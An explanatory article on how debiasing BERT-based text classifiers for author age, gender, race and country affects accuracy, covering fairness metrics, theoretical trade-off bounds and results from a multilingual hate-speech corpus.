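# Fairness and accuracy when BERT-type text classifiers are debiased for age, gender, race and country

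## BERT classifiers, demographic labels and the scores used

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as hateful or harmless, happy or sad, or nurse or surgeon. Many classifiers are built on BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, or a close relative. They often make different mistakes for different groups of people. A hate speech filter may delete harmless posts by Black authors more often than those by white authors, and an occupation classifier may overlook female surgeons more often than male ones. Debiasing means any change to the data, the training, the model's internal vectors or its output that is meant to shrink these differences. It can also make the classifier get fewer labels right. The size of this loss varies a good deal between age, gender, race and country, and between methods. It also depends on which score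 researchers use, and sometimes one score shows a loss while another shows a gain.

### From a text to a label

The model in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. In the smaller version of the model, each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers, and twelve layers then recompute each vector using the vectors of all the other tokens, to its left and right. By the last layer, the vector for "bank" in a text about rivers differs from the vector for "bank" in a text about loans. The classification token's final vector serves as the representation of the whole text.

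A classification layer turns the representation into a label. For K possible labels it holds a table W with K rows of 768 weights. Multiplying the representation h by each row gives one score per label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p = softmax(W h)

The output is the label with the highest probability. With two labels this layer has 1,536 weights, against about 110 million in BERT itself.

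Pretraining sets the values of those 110 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, selected 15% of the tokens, hid most of these, and trained the model to predict the selected tokens from the surrounding words. This stage needs no labels, but adapting BERT to classification does, and there are two ways to do it. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples and changes all the weights, including BERT's own. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a few thousand examples are typically enough. Frozen use leaves BERT's weights unchanged and trains only a new classifier on top.

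Freezing the model does not always lower performance much. Devlin and colleagues measured an F-score of 96.4 with fine-tuning and 96.1 with frozen vectors from the top four layers on a test of finding names in news text, though they added a fairly large new network on top of the frozen vectors. They also warn that the classification token's vector means little before fine-tuning, so people who freeze the model often average the vectors of all the tokens.

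The choice between freezing and fine-tuning a model matters for debiasing because a frozen model keeps whatever pretraining put into its vectors, including information about a text's author. Fine-tuning can erase that information. Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *SocioProbe*, found that further training on other tasks overwrote information about authors' gender and age in the last layers of the models they tested. Fine-tuning can presumably also strengthen such information if the labels in the training data correlate with the demographic group.

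Fine-tuned encoders such as BERT are still used to classify text, although BERT is old by the field's standards and large language models can now do the task from a written instruction alone. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares the two approaches on four benchmark datasets and favours the fine-tuned models when cost and delay are considered alongside accuracy.

### Who wrote the text and whom it mentions

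A demographic label can describe the person who wrote a text or the people the text is about. Fairness studies use both kinds, and results for one kind do not apply to the other.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released a set of nearly two million online comments, 450,000 of them annotated with the identities they mention. The concern is that words such as "gay" or "muslim" appear so often in abuse that a classifier treats the words themselves as toxic. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, labelled tweets in five languages by the tweet author's own age, gender, race and country, using profile photos and stated locations. They deliberately did not infer these labels from the tweets' wording, because any difference in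 classification between groups could then have come from that same wording.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, call bias against groups mentioned in a text explicit and bias against the text's author implicit. They point out that researchers can swap a group's name in a text for another and add the new text to the training data, but can't do this when only the author belongs to the group, because the text has no word to swap.

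A classifier can treat authors differently even when the text doesn't state who they are, mostly by responding to their style. Liu and colleagues give the example of a cheerful message about visiting a friend's new home. Their classifier, a type of convolutional network that predates BERT, labelled the message positive when it contained "yes" and "going", but negative when it contained "yup" and "goin", which are common among African Americans and unrelated to mood.

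They then produced the effect deliberately, using a training set with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and equal numbers of tweets by white and Black authors. But happy tweets outnumbered sad ones four to one for white authors, and the ratio was reversed for Black authors. The classifier missed about 21% of the happy tweets by white authors and about 63% of those by Black authors. When they also balanced happy and sad tweets within each group, the difference in how often the classifier predicted "happy" became small. The race labels in this dataset are based partly on the words in the tweets, so they correlate unusually strongly with writing style, and the effect is probably near the upper end of its range.

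The same effect appears in less contrived data, but it is weaker. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small recurrent network to tell whether a tweet addresses another user, on data balanced by gender and age. A second classifier could still recover the author's gender from the network's internal vectors in 60% of cases and the age group in 59%, where guessing gives 50%. How much can be recovered depends on the setting. Lauscher and colleagues used frozen vectors from RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, to predict an author's gender. The F-score was 80.7 on Facebook posts by public figures, but only 57.3 on posts by members of the US Congress, who write more formally.

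A text's topic, as well as its style, can lead a model to favour one demographic group. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three large language models recommend posts from a pool by 1,000 authors whose demographics were known from a survey. The models received only the text, but authors aged 65 and over were still over-represented by 3.5 percentage points, partly because the models favoured posts about news and social issues. Such posts make up 49% of what that age group writes, compared with 15% for authors aged 18 to 24. A model can therefore favour a group without identifying its members if it selects for something they do more often.

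Writing style is a poor guide to any one person's demographic group, though. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six language models three short exam answers and asked them to match each to its author. One model assigned a 17-year-old's formal, hedged answer to an adult in 90% of trials, while another matched it correctly in 33 of 36. Three texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but they illustrate that a classifier that relies on style will treat people according to how they write, and that a group average hides people who write unlike their group.

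### One table, many scores

Suppose a classifier picks out complaints from 200 customer messages, half by younger authors and half by older ones. The numbers are invented.

| | Younger, flagged | Younger, not flagged | Older, flagged | Older, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3 | 7 | 32 | 8 |
| Other message | 2 | 88 | 12 | 48 |

Complaints that the classifier flags are true positives (TP), and complaints that it misses are false negatives (FN). Other messages are false positives (FP) if it flags them and true negatives (TN) if it does not. N is the number of messages. The usual scores are calculated from these counts.

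| Score | Formula | Younger | Older | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 0.910 | 0.800 | 0.855 |
| F, complaints | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.400 | 0.762 | 0.707 |
| F, other messages | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.951 | 0.828 | 0.904 |
| Macro-F | plain mean of the two F's | 0.676 | 0.795 | 0.805 |
| Weighted-F | mean of the F's, weighted by class size | 0.896 | 0.801 | 0.855 |
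| AUC from labels only | (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2 | 0.639 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.300 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.022 | 0.200 | 0.093 |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / N | 0.050 | 0.440 | 0.245 |

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, and it is higher for younger authors. But the classifier finds only three of their ten complaints. The seven misses barely lower accuracy, because the other 90 of their 100 messages are not complaints and are easy to label.

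The F-measure, designed for such cases, combines a class's precision, the share of texts given its label that belong to the class, with its recall, the share of texts in the class that get the label: F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For complaints by younger authors, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/10, which gives an F of 0.4. Macro-F averages the F's of all classes with equal weight, so the ten complaints count as much as the ninety other messages, and the ranking of the two groups is reversed. Weighted-F weights each class by its size and ends up close to accuracy again. Opitz (2024) also proves, in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, that weighted-F does not always rise when a classifier gains a correct answer or fall when it gains an error.

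Two formulas are called macro-F. The table uses the mean of the per-class F scores, which gives the younger group 0.676. Some researchers instead average precision and recall over the classes and then combine the two averages, which would give 0.696. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the two formulas can differ widely on unbalanced data and recommends the one used in the table.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is calculated from the scores behind the labels and does not depend on the threshold for flagging. The table contains no scores, so its AUC row treats the label as a score with two values and counts ties as half. Real scores would break those ties, mostly correctly if the classifier is useful. Borkan and colleagues show that AUC can miss differences between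 groups. If a classifier gives every text from one group a somewhat higher score, the order within each group can still be perfect, but a single threshold can produce many more false positives in that group.

These scores do diverge in practice. Huang and colleagues trained BERT to detect hate speech in Polish tweets, about 9% of which are hateful. It reached an accuracy of 0.824 and a weighted-F of 0.782, but its macro-F was 0.478 and its AUC was 0.474, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

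### Gaps between groups

The true-positive gap is the difference between the two groups' true-positive rates, which is 0.800 − 0.300, or 50 percentage points. The false-positive gap is 0.200 − 0.022, or about 18 points. Some researchers instead add up how far each group's rate is from the overall rate. With two groups the result is the same, because the overall rate lies between the two groups' rates.

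Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the prediction, and a and b for two values of the group G. Demographic parity requires each group to receive the positive label equally often:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Equal opportunity requires this only among the texts that are truly positive, which amounts to a true-positive gap of zero:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

If the false-positive rates match as well, the classifier satisfies equalized odds. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they considered parity inadequate. In the example, the base rates of complaints are 10% for younger authors' messages and 40% for older authors' messages. A flawless classifier would miss parity by 30 percentage points, so enforcing parity must reduce accuracy, whereas equal opportunity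 and equalized odds both permit a flawless classifier. Parity also allows a classifier to pick the right texts in one group and arbitrary texts in the other, as long as it picks the same share of each group, which few people would call fair.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity with loans and college places in mind, where people want the positive label. In hate speech detection, the positive label gets a post deleted, so the post's author has more reason to care about the false-positive gap, which equal opportunity does not measure.

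Now suppose a debiasing step makes the classifier flag eleven more messages by younger authors, five of them complaints and six not. The true-positive rate for younger authors rises to 0.8, which closes the true-positive gap. Over all 200 messages, accuracy falls from 0.855 to 0.850 but macro-F rises from 0.805 to 0.812, so whether debiasing hurt performance depends on the score used. A false-positive gap of 11 points remains, so the classifier satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds.

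Giving everyone the same label also closes every gap, as Hardt and colleagues mention, but it makes the classifier worthless. In the example, a classifier that never flags anything still has an accuracy of 0.750, while its macro-F drops to 0.429. A small gap therefore means little without macro-F or AUC.

### Leakage

The gaps describe a classifier's output. Leakage describes the representation behind it. To measure it, researchers train a second classifier g to predict the protected attribute (the demographic label that should not influence errors) from the representation h, and report how often it succeeds on new texts:

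leakage = P(g(h) = G), compared with chance

The example has no vectors, but its labels alone leak the author's age group. Guessing "older" for every flagged message and "younger" for the rest is right for 44 + 95 = 139 of the 200 messages, or 69.5%, against 50% by chance. Even with flawless labels, the same guess would be right 65% of the time, because older authors complain more. Elazar and Goldberg train and test the second classifier on data in which each label is equally common in both groups, so anything it recovers about the group must come from something other than the label.

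They prove that in that balanced setting, a representation with no leakage guarantees demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The reverse does not hold, because a vector can contain the author's gender without the classification layer using it. The text can also still reveal a demographic attribute that the vector does not. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports that a simple classifier based on word frequencies could infer patients' race at above-chance rates from machine-written hospital summaries that seldom stated it, probably from illnesses, medicines and social history.

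### Where debiasing can act

A classifier can be debiased at four points. The first is the data, where one can change which texts the classifier learns from or how much each text counts. The second is the training objective, where one can keep the same texts but add differences between groups to the error minimized in training. The third is the representation, the vector passed from BERT to the classification layer, which one can try to make less informative about the group. The fourth is the output, where one can correct the trained model's scores or labels without changing the model. The method of Hardt and colleagues works at this last point and requires each person's group label at prediction time.

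## Why removing demographic information can lower accuracy

If two groups have different base rates, a classifier must get some labels wrong to satisfy demographic parity. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) derives the smallest error that parity allows.

### The cost of parity

Take two groups, a and b. Let p be a group's base rate, q the share of its texts that the classifier labels positive, and e its error rate. Within a group, p and q can differ only because of errors, and each wrong label moves q by the weight of one text. So

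|p_a − q_a| ≤ e_a and |p_b − q_b| ≤ e_b

Parity makes q_a and q_b the same number, q. The distance from p_a to p_b is no longer than the distance from p_a to q plus the distance from q to p_b, which gives the lower bound:

e_a + e_b ≥ |p_a − q| + |q − p_b| ≥ |p_a − p_b|

The two error rates therefore sum to at least the difference in base rates, whatever the classifier.

Suppose groups a and b each have 100 texts, of which 80 are positive in group a and 20 in group b. If a classifier must label the same share of each group positive, its error rates in the two groups sum to at least 0.6. Since the groups are equally large, its overall error rate is at least 0.3 and its accuracy is at most 70%. A classifier with access to every true label could reach 70% by labelling 50 texts positive in each group, with 30 errors in each. Labelling 80 texts positive in each group also gives 70% accuracy, but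 it puts all 60 errors in group b and lowers macro-F from 0.70 to 0.67. A program that ignores the text and labels all of group a positive and all of group b negative is 80% accurate.

The ceiling on overall accuracy also depends on the sizes of the groups, so a small overall loss can hide a very large one in a minority group. If group b made up a tenth of the texts, the classifier could get everything in group a right and 60% of group b wrong, and its accuracy would still be 94%.

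Requiring only approximate parity can allow higher accuracy. Zhao and Gordon show that the groups' error rates must sum to at least the base-rate difference minus the remaining parity gap, so allowing a gap of 20 points raises the maximum accuracy in the example from 70% to 80%. If the base rates are equal, as in the balanced tweets of Elazar and Goldberg, the lower bound on error is zero.

The bound applies to a classifier's total error, not to the error that debiasing adds. A classifier with 65% accuracy on the 80/20 data is already below the ceiling, and it may be able to reach parity just by getting different texts wrong. Something similar happened when Zhao and Gordon tried adversarial debiasing on US census records, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had a high income. In this method, a second network tries to predict gender from the main network's last hidden layer, and training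 penalizes the main network when the second one succeeds. Without debiasing, the error rate was 15.7% and the parity gap was 18.9 points. A moderate penalty cut the gap to 3.2 points and raised the error rate only to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as heavy raised the error rate to 20.1% and cut the gap by just another 0.4 points. With the moderate penalty, the bound requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 0.165. They already summed to 0.275 before debiasing, so the network had room to reduce the gap largely by changing which records it misclassified.

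### Erasure forces parity on every classifier

Erasing group information from a representation imposes parity on every classifier that uses that representation, even if the designer only wanted equal opportunity. A classifier labels the texts in some region of the vector space positive. If the vectors of groups a and b have the same distribution, that region contains the same share of each group, so the classifier labels the same share of each group positive. Erasure is stricter than parity because a classifier can label equal shares of both groups positive even when its representation still contains group information.

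Partial erasure has a weaker version of the same effect. Zhao and Gordon show that the error rates must sum to at least the base-rate difference minus the distance between the two groups' vectors. The distance is the largest difference, over all regions, between the shares of the two groups that fall in the region. For equally large groups, it can be converted into leakage: the best possible second classifier recovers the group with probability L = (1 + distance) / 2. In the 80/20 example this gives

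accuracy ≤ L + 0.2, for L between 0.5 and 0.8

Correct labels alone are enough to predict the group 80% of the time, so the upper bound on accuracy stays at 100% until leakage falls below 80%. It then drops by one point for each point of leakage removed, reaching 70% when leakage is at chance. These figures assume the best possible second classifier. A simple one may do no better than chance even when the representation still contains group information that it cannot use, so its failure does not guarantee parity.

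Erasure can also create the gaps that equal opportunity is meant to prevent. The classifier that labels 50 texts positive in each group misses 30 of the 80 positives in group a and none of the 20 in group b, a true-positive gap of 37.5 points. A perfect classifier has no such gap. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that the conflict is general. In each group, the share labelled positive is

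q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If both rates are the same in the two groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

q_a − q_b = (p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires a classifier to flag each group at the same rate. If base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies parity and has the same true and false positive rates in every group must have a true positive rate equal to its false positive rate. It then flags real positives no more often than real negatives, so it is useless. Elazar and Goldberg could prove that a representation that leaks no demographic information guarantees equal error rates only because their data had equal base rates.

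Smola and Smola also derived an upper limit on how much predictive signal, measured as TPR − FPR, can remain under approximate fairness. They compared this limit with the results of three kinds of network trained to produce fair representations, using two datasets of census incomes and one of criminal records. Most of the networks fell well below the limit, so they lost more signal than the theory requires. A method that constrained the final decisions instead came close to the limit when the permitted gaps were small.

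One likely reason is entanglement, where the same numbers in a vector carry information about both the group and the label. In a biography, the word "midwife" suggests both that the person is a woman and that she works in health care. A method that removes the gender information may also remove some of the job information, even if the two could in principle be separated more cleanly. Erasure experiments on biographies, described later, measure this loss for BERT.

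### Why equal opportunity still has a cost

Equal opportunity permits a perfect classifier, so Zhao and Gordon's bound does not apply to it. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy parity, which requires equal overall error rates. But real classifiers work from imperfect features, so enforcing either criterion can still lower their accuracy.

Suppose two groups have 100 texts each and 50 positives each. The features only reveal how likely a text is to be positive:

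| Chance of being positive | Texts in group a | Texts in group b |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 |
| 30% | 0 | 40 |
| 10% | 50 | 20 |

The most accurate classifier flags only the texts in the top row. It labels 90 texts correctly in group a and 82 in group b, for an overall accuracy of 86%, but it finds 45 of the 50 positives in group a and only 36 in group b. To find nine more in group b and match group a, it would have to flag 30 of the texts with a 30% chance of being positive, and accuracy would fall to 80%. Leaving ten of the top-row texts in group a unflagged instead gives both groups a true-positive rate of 0.72 and an overall accuracy of 82%. Equal opportunity therefore lowers accuracy by four points here, although the base rates are equal, and the most accurate way to achieve it is to find fewer of the positives in group a.

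The experiments of Smola and Smola show the same pattern. When they equalized both error rates exactly, the harder-to-predict group kept as much signal as any threshold could give it, and only the other group lost signal. People who want equal opportunity probably want the opposite remedy, which is to improve the features for group b. In the example, features that separated likely from unlikely positives among the 30% texts would both raise accuracy and reduce the gap.

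Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use the general form of this rule. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate classifier labels a text positive if its chance of being positive is at least 1/2. Under equal opportunity, each group gets its own threshold:

group a: 1 / (2 − λ/π_a)
group b: 1 / (2 + λ/π_b)

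Here π is the share of all texts that are positive and belong to the group, and λ is a correction that grows as the permitted gap shrinks. λ is positive if group a starts with the higher true-positive rate. Every text whose probability of being positive falls between 1/2 and its group's threshold gets its less likely label. This reduces the expected number of correct labels by 0.1 for a text with a 55% chance of being positive, and by 0.8 for one with a 90% chance. The total loss therefore depends on how many texts the correction affects and how far their probabilities are from 1/2.

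Limited data adds to this, because researchers have to estimate the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues prove a guarantee for equal opportunity in which the number of examples sufficient for a given precision and correction can grow with the inverse fourth power of π, so halving the share of texts that are positives from a small group could multiply that number by sixteen. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer examples may be enough in practice, but in hate speech data both the positive class and some of the groups are small.

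Estimation errors can also affect the groups unequally. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a single linear model used for two groups. They find that limited data may raise the overall loss only slightly while increasing one group's error and reducing the other's, so the fitted model doesn't achieve the balance its designer chose. If the relation between features and outcomes differs greatly between the groups, they recommend collecting similar amounts of data from each. They find similar effects in logistic regression, the usual classifier for two labels on top of frozen BERT vectors.

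### The frontier between utility and equal error rates

Between no debiasing and exactly equal error rates lies a range of compromises. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, describes the best of them using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Separation is the general name for equalized odds, and it also covers tasks with more than two labels or groups. Xu gives each classifier two coordinates:

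utility u = I(Ŷ; Y)
violation v = I(Ŷ; G | Y)

Utility is the information the prediction gives about the true label. Violation is the information it gives about the group when the true label is known, and it is zero exactly when separation holds. On the 80/20 data, a perfect classifier has a utility of one bit and no violation. The classifier that labels 50 texts positive in each group has a utility of 0.12 bits and a violation of 0.12 bits, so by these measures parity makes the classifier less useful and less fair.

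The frontier is the highest utility available at each level of fairness violation. Xu proves that it is concave if the classifier may use randomness. Choosing at random between two classifiers for each text, and recording the choice, can reach any point on the straight line between their coordinates, so the frontier can never fall below that line. Each further reduction in violation therefore lowers utility by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size, and the last steps towards equal error rates usually lower it the most.

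How quickly utility falls as a classifier is made fairer depends on the data. On records of a bank's marketing campaign, Xu found that allowing a very small fairness violation preserved almost all utility, but removing it entirely reduced utility sharply. On the census income data, utility declined gradually. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, show that slightly relaxing demographic parity recovers more accuracy when the representation places many texts close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. They trained networks to arrange their representations this way, and adjusting the thresholds afterwards worked about as well as retraining for each level of fairness.

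Xu also finds that a conflict is unavoidable if the features reveal nothing about the group beyond what the true label reveals and every label occurs in every group. A classifier with perfect separation can then do no better than the best classifier that ignores the group label, so any utility gained from the group label comes with some violation of separation. The census data roughly fitted this pattern. A network that did not receive gender had almost no violation, while one that received it had higher utility and some violation.

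Text rarely meets the condition, because writing style reveals something about the author even among texts with the same label. None of Xu's five datasets consists of text, and Xu leaves open exactly when the conflict is unavoidable. But the concavity result does apply to text and is a reason to compare debiasing methods at the same level of fairness, because a method that stops slightly short of equal error rates may show a much smaller loss of accuracy than one that reaches them.

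### If the labels are biased

All these reasons to expect lower accuracy depend on the labels being correct. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) points out that accuracy usually means agreement with the recorded labels, which may be biased. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a fairness constraint can raise accuracy on the true labels when the recorded ones are biased.

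Suppose group b makes up a quarter of the data and half of each group's texts look positive. The best possible classifier is right 90% of the time in both groups. Annotators wrongly mark 60% of group b's true positives as negative. Only 36% of the group b texts that look positive are therefore labeled positive, so the classifier that best fits the recorded labels classifies all of group b as negative.

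Equal opportunity rules this out. A classifier that finds no positives in group b would have to find none in group a, where the labels are sound and the errors would be expensive. The best classifier remains allowed, because the annotators' mistakes were random. It flags 90% of the positives that are still recorded in group b, just as it does in group a. For these numbers, the accuracies are:

| | On recorded labels | On true labels |
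|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 87.5% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 84% | 90% |

A researcher with only the recorded labels would report that fairness cost 3.5 points, when it actually gained ten.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The best classifiers for the two groups must flag the same share of texts and have the same error rate, with errors spread evenly, so the true base rates are equal. Only one group's data may be biased, and the bias must affect its positive examples at random, regardless of their content. The classifier must be able to use group membership, and data must be unlimited. The biased group must also be small enough and the task predictable enough. For example, the result holds for any rate of mislabelling below 100% if the group is at most a third of the data and the best classifier's error rate is below 25%.

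The choice of constraint also matters. Equalized odds fails when positives are mislabelled, because flagging them correctly raises the measured false-positive rate. Demographic parity fails when positives are missing from the data. If half the positives are missing from a group that was half positive, a perfect classifier flags only a third of what remains, and parity would force it to flag more. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) relaxes the assumption that errors are evenly spread and extends the result to arbitrary data, provided that the best classifier on the true labels is itself fair and robust.

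Evidence from real data is scarce because it requires both biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024) compares debiasing methods on a school-performance dataset that has both. When trained on the biased labels, the methods showed the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy on biased test labels, but accuracy rose with fairness on unbiased test labels. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This result comes from a single dataset, and the benefit depends on the kind of bias and the method. *How to be fair?* (2024) finds that reweighing the training data corrected for a biased selection of examples but not for biased labels.

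In hate speech detection, the more worrying labelling error is marking a harmless post as hateful. Blum and Stangl's argument still works with "harmless" as the positive label, but then it helps to equalize the false-positive rate for hate speech across groups. Equalizing the share of hateful posts found would not correct that error.

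## Hate speech in five languages: age, gender, race and country

Accuracy losses from debiasing are hard to compare across attributes when each attribute has its own dataset, because the task and the texts also differ. The Multilingual Twitter Corpus, released by Huang and colleagues in 2020, largely avoids this problem. It labels tweets by their authors' age, gender, race and country for a single task, hate speech detection. In a 2023 experiment on this corpus, debiasing for country lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while debiasing for age, gender or race changed it by about half a point or less. Most of the difference between country and the other attributes is probably noise.

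### The corpus and its labels

Huang and colleagues requested 16 published collections of Twitter hate speech data and obtained seven. The collections used different labels, so the researchers converted every label to either hateful or not hateful.

| Language | Authors | Tweets | Hateful | Median age | Female | White | In main country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64,067 | 83,077 | 37.0% | 29 | 49.9% | 50.5% | 59.9% (US) |
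| Italian | 3,810 | 5,671 | 19.5% | 43 | 30.7% | 98.1% | 77.8% (Italy) |
| Polish | 86 | 10,919 | 8.9% | 38 | 32.4% | 89.5% | 79.5% (Poland) |
| Portuguese | 600 | 1,852 | 20.5% | 26 | 56.9% | 50.8% | 43.7% (Brazil) |
| Spanish | 4,600 | 4,831 | 39.7% | 27 | 46.3% | 54.9% | 33.9% (Spain) |

English makes up 78% of the tweets. The Polish tweets come from only 86 popular accounts, averaging 127 tweets each. If the data was split randomly by tweet rather than by author, nearly all of these people appear in both the training and test data. The comparison between Polish men and women then covers about 58 men and 28 women, so a few prolific accounts could produce a gap.

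Huang and colleagues inferred age, gender and race by running Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, on profile photos. They determined country by looking up the profile's location with Google Maps. They reduced each attribute to two groups: at or below the median age or above it, female or male, white or non-white, and inside or outside the language's main country. This keeps the groups reasonably large, but their meaning changes with the language. The median age is 26 in the Portuguese data and 43 in the Italian data. The country split for Portuguese separates tweets from Brazil from all others, and Portuguese differs in vocabulary and grammar between Brazil and Portugal. The country split for Italian probably captures something quite different.

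To check the Face++ labels, Huang and colleagues had three crowdworkers label the photos of 50 users per language and took the majority vote. Face++ agreed with the vote for 82.8% of users on age, 88.4% on race and 94.4% on gender. The lowest figures were 76% for age in Spanish and 78% for race in Portuguese. With 50 users per language, each of these figures could easily be ten points off. The crowdworkers saw only photos, so the check measures whether Face++ and people judge faces alike, not whether they are right about someone's age or race. In Italian, Face++ agreed with the vote on race for 96% of users, but it labelled 98% of users white. There was no such check for country.

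Errors in these labels mix the two groups together, which can hide part of a real gap. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may be more common for some groups than others. They argue that a difference between the groups still shows that the classifier is biased, even if the groups don't exactly match their labels.

They also tested how well simple classifiers could predict authors' attributes from the words, parts of speech or topics in the English tweets. Age was the most predictable attribute, and words were the most useful features. If predictability alone determined how much accuracy debiasing loses, removing age should lose the most. The words that best predicted race included slurs and swear words for one group and "abuse", "feminism" and "feminists" for the other. These differences probably reflect how the original researchers collected their tweets as much as how people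 of different races write.

The first BERT results on the corpus are a poor baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost through debiasing. On English tweets, Huang and colleagues' BERT classifier had an AUC of 0.581, not much better than guessing, while their recurrent network reached 0.938. BERT's false-positive gap between age groups was only 1.2 points, compared with 11.8 for the recurrent network, but when a classifier can hardly detect hate speech, there is little room for its results to differ between groups. Later researchers got far better results from BERT on the same tweets, but also much larger gaps.

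### Pulling the groups together

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model and Evaluation*, used contrastive learning to fine-tune multilingual BERT, which is pretrained on many languages. They added a term to the training objective that makes the vectors of two tweets more similar if the tweets have the same hate speech label but were written by people from different groups. For example, the vector of a harmless tweet by a woman moves closer to those of harmless tweets by men.

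Training processes the tweets in batches of 32. For tweet i, let Q be the set of tweets in the batch that have the same label but come from the other group. If v_i is the vector of tweet i, its contribution to the debiasing term is

L_i = − Σ_{q in Q} log [ exp(sim(v_i, v_q) / τ) / Σ_{k ≠ i} exp(sim(v_i, v_k) / τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the term. The sum in the denominator covers every other tweet in the batch.

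Suppose tweet i is harmless and by an older author, and the batch has three other tweets: a harmless one by a younger author, with a similarity to tweet i of 0.5; a harmless one by an older author, with a similarity of 0.9; and a hateful one, with a similarity of 0.1. If τ is 0.5, the fraction in the formula is 2.72 / (2.72 + 6.05 + 1.22) = 0.27, and the loss is 1.30. If training raises the younger author's similarity to 0.9, the fraction becomes 0.45 and the loss falls to 0.79. Moving either the hateful tweet or the other older author's tweet further away would also reduce the loss. But the term also pulls the other older author's tweet towards the same younger author's tweet, so the two older authors' tweets cannot move far apart.

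A second term has the same form but pulls together tweets with the same label in different languages. Lin and colleagues call this language fusion. The full objective is

L = α L_fusion + β L_debias + (1 − α − β) L_class

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss. An automatic search chose the weights α and β and the temperatures. The model uses the demographic labels only in training, so it does not need to know who wrote a new tweet.

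The debiasing term compares only tweets with the same label, so it pushes the classifier toward equalized odds rather than demographic parity. If harmless tweets had the same distribution of vectors in both groups, and hateful tweets did too, any classifier that used the vectors would have the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups, even if hateful tweets were more common in one. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound therefore gives no reason to expect a loss of accuracy here. The term might raise accuracy, because it separates hateful tweets from harmless ones.

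The method may suit country less well than the other attributes, because the meaning of "inside the main country" depends on the language, while female and male mean roughly the same thing in all five. The tweets in Q can be in any language, so the term can pull an English tweet from the United States towards a Spanish tweet from outside Spain.

### The results for each attribute

Lin and colleagues compared their method with a baseline, multilingual BERT trained jointly on all five languages without either extra term. The baseline scored 76.28% accuracy, 68.21 macro-F and 75.22 weighted-F (both out of 100), and 0.758 AUC. The table shows how debiasing for each attribute changed these scores. The last two columns give the false-positive gap before and after debiasing, the first averaged over the languages and the second calculated on all tweets pooled.

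| Attribute | Accuracy | Macro-F | Weighted-F | AUC | Gap within languages | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.04 | +0.93 | +0.38 | +0.023 | 0.0645 → 0.0536 | 0.0306 → 0.0159 |
| Gender | −0.53 | +1.05 | +0.26 | +0.018 | 0.0645 → 0.0358 | 0.0126 → 0.0028 |
| Race | +0.29 | +0.01 | +0.11 | +0.015 | 0.0278 → 0.0227 | 0.0540 → 0.0443 |
| Country | −1.50 | −0.24 | −0.96 | +0.009 | 0.0562 → 0.0451 | 0.0059 → 0.0152 |

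Country comes last on all four performance scores, and it is the only attribute whose pooled gap grew. For age and race, debiasing does not appear to reduce performance. For gender, accuracy falls but macro-F rises.

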